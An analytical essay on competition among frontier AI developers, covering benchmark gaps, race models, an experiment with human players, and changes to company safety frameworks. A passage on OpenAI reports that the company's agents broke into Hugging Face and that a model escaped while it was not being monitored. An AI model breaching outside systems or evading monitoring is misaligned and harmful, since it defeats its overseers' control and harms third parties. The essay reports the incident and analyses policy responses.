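Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its public scores suggested. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

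### The 2.7 per cent lead

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 gives a very different impression. According to Business Today (2026), it concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", and that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The American model reportedly scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of the lower score, but that percentage is almost meaningless.

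Arena's scores work like Elo ratings in chess, where only the difference between two players matters:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A difference of 39 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0975)) = 0.556, so the American model should win about 56 per cent of its comparisons with the Chinese one, excluding ties.

The scale has no natural zero, so shifting every score by the same amount changes the percentage lead but leaves the predicted win rate at 56 per cent. Subtracting 1,000 would give the two models 503 and 464 points, an American lead of 8.4 per cent. Adding 10,000 to the original scores would shrink the lead to 0.3 per cent.

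In mid-March 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Kimi K2.5, ten points behind GPT-5.4 Pro and about seven months behind the American frontier. Seven months sounds like a much wider gap than a 56 per cent win rate, and the dates of the two measurements don't explain the difference.

One likely reason is that Arena's voters ask whatever they like, and when both models can answer a request well, the vote depends on style and taste. Epoch AI's index, by contrast, includes very hard problems that the weaker model fails.

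The two figures also measure different things, so both could be right. A win rate is how often people prefer the leader's answers, while a lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's level. If the best American model of August 2025 would also win 44 per cent of votes against the best one of March 2026, a 39-point gap would correspond to a seven-month lag. Comparing Arena scores for successive American models could test this.

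The AI Index also states that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". That doesn't match Epoch AI's index, where every leader has been American. It also seems inconsistent with the State of AI Report, an investor-run review, which found around July 2026 that no Chinese model had yet reached first place on Arena. The AI Index may be counting ties, or first places in narrower rankings.

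### What public scores miss

Companies don't release every model they have. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though it may not have been the version Anthropic later described. If scaling01's estimated score of 161 is right for the February version, that model was almost five points better than any public model at the time. OpenAI released nothing as strong until 23 April. It led the public index throughout those two months but may have been behind Anthropic in private, unless it also had an unreleased model. Epoch AI warns that unreleased models may also make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

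Selective publication of benchmark results can hide a lot about a model, as Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks.

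Many changes of leader are too small to trust. The 17 changes raised the record by an average of 2.1 points, while the 90 per cent intervals around recent leaders' scores are four to six points wide. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in Epoch AI's earlier data but trails it by 0.8 in the September data. A lead of a few weeks on this index is therefore usually within the margin of error. The gap of about six months between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is more reliable, since their intervals barely overlap.

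## Why a close race could make developers less careful

Explanations of a race usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two developers each choose between testing a model fully and rushing it out. The table below shows hypothetical payoffs for one developer, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

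| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 3 | 1 |
| Developer rushes | 4 | 2 |

Each developer scores higher by rushing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes). Both therefore rush and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested.

The game doesn't include how far ahead one player is, so it can't explain why a close race would be worse than any other. It also lets players choose only full caution or none, and it is played only once, so neither can respond to what the other does.

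The table may also misrepresent developers' motives. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. He said "I think so," and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). If they meant it, the 4 in the table is too high. Suppose it is 2.5, because rushing risks a disaster that would also ruin the developer. Each developer then prefers to test if the other tests and to rush if the other rushes. The obstacle is then a lack of trust, which is easier to overcome than the temptation to rush while the other tests, but still hard. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

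### A model in which the lead matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models caution as a matter of degree that depends on a team's lead over its rivals. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

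A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference the lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower has two options:

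- It can overtake, which requires a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with about that probability, so overtaking is worth s − Δ.
- It can concede. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so conceding is worth s(1 − e).

Overtaking is better if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore be as careful as Δ/e without tempting the follower. Going lower would add risk and gain nothing, and s cannot exceed 1, so:

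leader's safety level = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2. Conceding is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the follower has no reason to try. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, overtaking would have been worth 0.3 and conceding only 0.25. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The formula used here is the one Armstrong and colleagues give.

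The model measures a lead in units of safety rather than months. A follower could close a lead of 0.2 by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. If dropping every precaution saved a developer a year, a figure guessed only for illustration, the six-month lead that Anthropic and OpenAI have over the developers behind them would be 0.5. Those two companies are level with each other, and the model predicts that level rivals take no precautions. Both do take precautions, so the model can't be literally true, but it may still be right that a smaller lead means less caution.

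### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens with more teams, and with teams that know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
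| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely in all three rows, mainly because a larger field narrows the gap between the top teams or lowers each team's chance of winning. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

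A race is always at least as safe when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, as when they know only their own or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is just behind sees that it has to cut precautions to stay ahead, while a team with no information chooses its precautions for the average case. Races are usually less safe when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, but the opposite can be true when enmity is low and skill matters little.

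These results depend on the race happening only once, with one prize. Companies that release a new model every couple of months can watch each other and respond with later models.

### What later models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

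The same model gives two results that run against common advice. Restricting firms' resources can backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources may spend some of the extra on safety. The model also predicts that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals will slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about a lab acting alone. In Gan's model, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 4.1 per cent. If only one lab followed the rule, its rivals would also slow down, but by less than they would under the common rule.

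Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to go that fast. The model therefore can't show that labs would race at this speed, but it does show how much slower they would choose to go if they decided together, provided the scenario is right. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest makes the labs choose the assumed speed.

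Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on speed. Audits might lead labs to spend more on safety, but each lab would still gain just as much from going faster. Even if every lab had to put a quarter of its compute into safety, up from 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 per cent.

Countries may face different incentives from companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium if they fear losing control of the technology.

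### Hidden progress

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

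What the firms do depends on how the danger from racing compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain an agreement to keep pace with safety research. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, keeping pace is stable but a permanent race is not. Danger can therefore restrain firms without government intervention, but only if the threat to their own profits is large enough. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also bore some of society's losses.

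Secrecy makes the agreement harder to sustain. Suppose rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, after a lag of L. A firm that breaks the agreement can then develop at full speed for the length of the lag before anyone notices, building a lead of (1 − g)L that its rival can't undo. In the middle range of danger, the agreement holds only if the lag is short enough.

Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the values above, plus a discount rate of 3 (how heavily firms discount later profits) and a constant danger of 0.9, the agreement survives a lag of up to 0.61 units of time. At a danger of 0.6, the longest lag is only 0.09. These units don't correspond to real months, but the comparison shows that firms that see less danger can tolerate much less secrecy. Such lags do exist. For example, Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks before the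 company announced it.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team can use information only to judge how far it must cut its precautions. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to catch a firm that breaks an agreement. Publishing capability data might therefore help firms that have agreed to slow down and make things worse for firms that have not.

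Even when both firms want to stop, detecting sooner that the other has stopped doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and find that very slow detection can keep both firms racing until disaster is certain. But if the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can make each prefer to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

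### Staged release

Caution can also mean choosing who gets a model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) models a lab whose new AI model could help both software defenders and attackers. Defenders have to build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Defenders therefore gain little if both sides get the model at once, but they benefit from getting it first. The lab weighs that benefit against what it loses by waiting.

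For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks, which lowered attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round. The exact length means little because Landolt and colleagues could not observe the cost of delay, and they estimated the models' hacking abilities by asking five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1.

The model has one lab, and the paper leaves competition between labs to future work. But in the model, the best head start gets shorter as the losses from delay grow, and a close rival would probably increase those losses.

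### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

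| Choice | Points if rival plays Safe | Points if rival plays Unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything:

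chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The loser faced no such risk. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 6.8 |

Two players who always played Safe could expect 59 points each. Compared with that, Unsafe play was slightly better for both players at the lowest risk level and far worse at the highest. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time in every group.

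The data supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players did not choose Safe more often at 90 per cent risk than at 60 per cent. Cohen's d was −0.03, meaning that the group averages differed by 3 per cent of a standard deviation. The researchers also measured players' appetite for risk beforehand with a choice of gambles, and it did not predict how they played.

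The group with 10 per cent risk played Unsafe more often than the other two groups, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. But the researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the others. In regressions that control for nationality and other traits, the differences are not statistically significant.

The other findings come from exploratory analysis, which is better at suggesting hypotheses than confirming them. The clearest is that players copied their rivals. Someone whose rival had just played Unsafe had 1.8 to 2.4 times the odds of playing Unsafe next, depending on the regression. This finding is quite believable because people also copy each other in many other repeated games.

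The finding in the title, that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, is weaker. In the fullest regression, when both players had just played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). Without the control for the player's first-round choice, p rises to 0.113. The estimates are reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those who were ahead choosing it more often. Earlier contest experiments give the idea some support. Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning.

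The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival and the researchers never varied how close that rival was at the start. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had language models play the game in groups of two to five. Adding players had no consistent effect, and responses varied between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race, so the result is weak evidence about whether more companies would mean more risk.

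### From players to companies

A player in the experiment decided alone, within two minutes, for a prize of £2. A frontier developer has a board, lawyers and safety staff, and its decisions can take weeks. These people could slow a race, but only if one of them can stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking each company who has that power, whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors continued, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power. A board that has never stopped a release may still restrain the company, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

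Boards also answer to investors. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs revenue soon, so its board may add to the pressure to move quickly. That haste would count as racing only if the revenue depends on staying ahead of a rival.

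The experiment's winners knew their risk exactly and could lose everything they had earned, a harsher penalty than companies usually face. But their setbacks hurt nobody else. A company's failure may mostly harm people outside it, and the company pays only if a court can establish what happened and who was responsible. Even then, the civil penalties may be small, like those California is seeking from OpenAI.

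Reputation could make companies more careful than the players, who were anonymous, never met again and could not talk to one another. Companies have customers who remember what they did, and they can communicate with one another in public. But each player could see the rival's progress and accumulated risk after every round, while developers see much less of each other's unreleased work. By Fudenberg and Koh's argument, this makes restraint harder to sustain.

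The tendency to copy a rival is probably the finding that applies best to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on the size of the prize and a board can reason the same way as an individual. The 58 per cent overall rate of Unsafe choices is the least likely to apply, since it depends on the point values the researchers happened to choose.

### When caution pays

All these models assume that safety costs speed and that speed wins. The opposing argument is that customers, insurers and courts can make caution profitable. A bank choosing between two similar models may pick the one with better evidence of testing. An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it, and a court can make it pay for harm it should have prevented. For a developer facing these pressures, rushing is worthwhile only if:

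extra profit from rushing > added chance of failure × cost of failure to the developer

Suppose that skipping six weeks of tests earns a developer $300 million and raises the chance of a serious failure by two percentage points. Skipping them would then be profitable on average only if the failure would cost the developer less than $15 billion.

A close rival makes an early launch more valuable, because first place is at stake, but it also makes a failure more expensive, because customers can switch to a nearly equal product. The models of racing include only the first effect, so they can't show which is larger.

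Caution can also be a selling point. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla reportedly used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. Such access gives defenders a reason to value a slower launch.

The argument works best for harms that are fairly common, visible and easy to trace to one developer, such as a leak of customers' data. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Buyers can't judge the risk of something that has never happened, insurers have no past claims to base prices on, and a company can't lose more than it owns. If a failure cost society $1 trillion and the developer were worth $100 billion, the developer would have reason to take into account at most a tenth of the damage. Even a threat to the developer's own survival may not be enough. In Gan's model, labs race even though a catastrophe would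 destroy every lab's stake. They do so mainly because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and only partly because each ignores what the others would lose. A company might therefore compete hard on reliability while cutting tests for the most severe risks.

### Data that would separate the two views

The two views make different predictions about things that someone could measure.

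| Measure | If racing pressure is stronger | If rewards for caution are stronger |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's testing time when a rival gets closer | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Customers after a publicised failure | Mostly stay | Move to a rival with a better record |
| Insurance premiums | Vary little with testing | Fall with more testing |
| Court awards and settlements | Smaller than the profit from launching early | Larger than that profit |

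Testing time is the most direct measure of how careful a developer is, but a simple correlation between testing time and the closeness of the race would be misleading. A developer might test less because its tools improved or because the new model was only a small update. Better data would follow the same developer over many releases and record the staff hours spent on testing, the risks tested for, and the problems still open at launch. Testing for severe risks should be counted separately, because the rewards for caution are likely to be weakest there.

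Surprise releases, such as Kimi K3's in July 2026, offer a way to check whether competition causes developers to cut testing. If American developers had already scheduled tests for models due that summer, their internal calendars would show whether they shortened those tests afterwards. Rivals may have seen the release coming, so researchers would also need to know when each company first expected it.

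Researchers could also improve the experiment by randomly assigning players a distant rival, a close one or none, making some setbacks hurt everyone, and adding customers who can see each company's safety record before they buy. If players with a close rival became more careful once customers could see their record, that would be evidence that caution can be profitable in a race. Researchers would still need insurers' prices and companies' testing schedules to show whether it is profitable enough outside the laboratory.

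## How companies have behaved under competition

Theories of racing predict that developers take less care when rivals are close, and company conduct provides a partial test of this prediction. A case is good evidence for it only if the company became less cautious and gave competition as a reason. Several often-cited cases meet only one of these conditions.

| Case | Effect on caution | Is competition a documented cause? |
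|---|---|---|
| Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks | Permission to relax safeguards | Yes, in the clauses themselves |
| Anthropic's revised policy, February 2026 | Weaker promise to pause | Yes, with other reasons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro released before its safety report, 2025 | Later disclosure | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" petition, July 2026 | No direct effect | Yes, as the reason companies can't slow down alone |
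| Resignations, autumn 2026 | Alleged lack of care | Unclear |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos, April 2026 | More caution | No |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | More caution | No |
| Proposals for coordinated limits, June and November 2026 | None yet | Yes, as the reason for coordinating |

### Clauses about rivals

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Some also take into account that rivals may be less careful.

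OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the best-known clause of this kind: if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

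GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, like OpenAI, indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a new model protects few people if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's.

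It works less well if everyone applies it repeatedly. Suppose each developer accepts a model up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already available. After seven releases, the accepted risk would nearly double (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95). OpenAI's last condition would prevent this increase, because a company that has to stay more protective than its rival can approach the rival's level of risk but not exceed it.

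These clauses plainly exist because of competition, but they are only permissions, and they show that a company has planned for careless rivals. Only a case in which the company used its clause would show that rivalry had made it less cautious. OpenAI has at least promised to announce any such use publicly.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

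Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model. In the February text, that means roughly a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. The table compares how the two versions treat such a model when its safeguards are not ready.

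| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Don't train or deploy | Delay, but only while the lead lasts |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Don't train or deploy | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Don't train or deploy | No commitment to delay |

The promise is now weakest when a careless rival is close, which is when theories of racing predict the most danger. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, so the first row would not have applied then. The second row requires strong evidence about every close rival's safeguards, and Anthropic admits it will often not know which situation it is in.

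Some parts of the new policy are as strong as before or stronger. Anthropic still plans to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It also added risk reports on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In April it clarified that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. By July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company "would strongly consider" doing so, though this statement of intent is much easier to depart from than a rule.

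Competition is better documented as a cause in this case than in any of the others. The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

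Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its announcement. It wrote that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. A model might pass every quick test of biological knowledge without anyone knowing whether it made an attack more likely, and longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were out before they finished. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone, such as a security standard against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would still have faced the problems with testing and security.

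Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, a careful company pausing while careless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", so the policy changed in response to expected competition. The revision took effect the day Anthropic's staff first had a version of Claude Mythos, a model probably stronger than anything then on public sale. Anthropic may therefore have been privately ahead when it loosened a promise for fear of falling behind. It may also have acted because its own models were approaching levels at which the old promise would have become harder to keep, since it said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

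Companies can also weaken a framework without mentioning rivals. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change these documents, records one framework in which the response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be small, because both versions call for reducing the risk to a moderate level. The developer disclosed the change in its change log, but the entry records what changed, which isn't enough to show that competition was the reason.

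Companies can copy a rival's precautions as well as its shortcuts, and frameworks have also spread this way. Anthropic says it hoped to start a "race to the top", and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and governments were pressing for such policies too.

### Late reports, resignations and a petition

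Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a summary of the model's tests, until April, so people used the model for weeks without that information. Google explained that the first release was experimental, without mentioning rivals. Its late disclosure does not show that it tested the model less.

Reports about safety staff are also hard to interpret. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper is right, OpenAI may have disbanded the team for reasons other than competition.

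The resignations that autumn were more public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

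People who give up a well-paid job to make a complaint probably believe it, and Robinson's job gave him a close view of how OpenAI handled safety. But a complaint about irresponsible conduct or a broken culture doesn't establish that competition was the cause. People who leave in protest are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

In the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, employees of leading AI companies say that society may need to buy time to deal with new risks, but that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The petition had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and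 Meta.

The petition's signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing commits no company to anything. The petition is good evidence that many people inside these companies feel pressure from rivals, but it doesn't identify a test that someone skipped because of that pressure.

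The explanation is also convenient for the companies, because it makes the pace of development a problem for governments to solve. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. The petition is therefore less independent than a list of employees might suggest, though the signers may still be right about the pressure.

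### What restraint cost

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI released a public model of similar strength 16 days later. Anthropic did not top Epoch AI's public index until it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

Withholding the model from general release looks like a real sacrifice, because Anthropic gave up a chance at first place and whatever that release would have earned. The net loss is harder to estimate, since some customers did have access and the announcement brought the company a great deal of attention. A general release might also have led to attacks that people could trace to Anthropic's model. Even so, Anthropic held the model back, whereas the simplest version of the racing argument implies that a company with a close rival would have released it.

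The setback from OpenAI's pause was easier to measure. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

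OpenAI did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a fifth of the machine, which would be true only if OpenAI monitored all its computing. If monitored work made up 30 per cent of the total, monitoring would add 6 per cent to that total.

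Constantin also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Competition may have made this mistake more likely by leaving less time to check, but Pachocki doesn't mention competition in his explanation.

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its published framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so this commitment seems to have affected what the company did. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios'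 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the new version could be stricter or looser.

OpenAI does not seem to have lost its position because of the delay. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release. Later that month, GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's best model on Artificial Analysis' index. A company can evidently pause some of its training for two weeks and stay at the front, but this is little evidence of whether it could do so after a six-month pause. OpenAI also paused partly because its own systems were at risk.

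Companies give up less by proposing coordinated limits than they do with either of these. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reports. It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

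Neither proposal requires its author to slow down before others do, so each is consistent with either a sincere wish to coordinate or a wish to look responsible without giving anything up. Developers could show they are sincere by agreeing to something burdensome, such as inspections of their training runs. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked for faster action in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, which called on developers to immediately agree on a framework for pacing development, without waiting for the federal government.

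### Scorecards and expert opinion

Systematic comparisons should be more reliable than individual cases, which are easy to pick selectively. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

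They also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Any race to the top has been slow. The gap is largest for governance, where companies could copy each other most easily. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

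The scores don't support a simple link between competitive pressure and weak promises, though. Anthropic, which faces the closest competition, scored four times as high as Cohere, which is not at the frontier. Larger developers may simply have more staff to write policies. Stelling and colleagues also caution that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that written commitments may not match practice. Anthropic's score, the highest, is for a policy it has since replaced with version 3.0.

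The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers testing and openness as well as frameworks. The institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and solid tests for dangerous autonomous behaviour, but recommends reversing changes made in version 3.0. It says the industry's frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. It attributes the recent wave of fuller frameworks partly to approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU, which are separate from competitive pressure.

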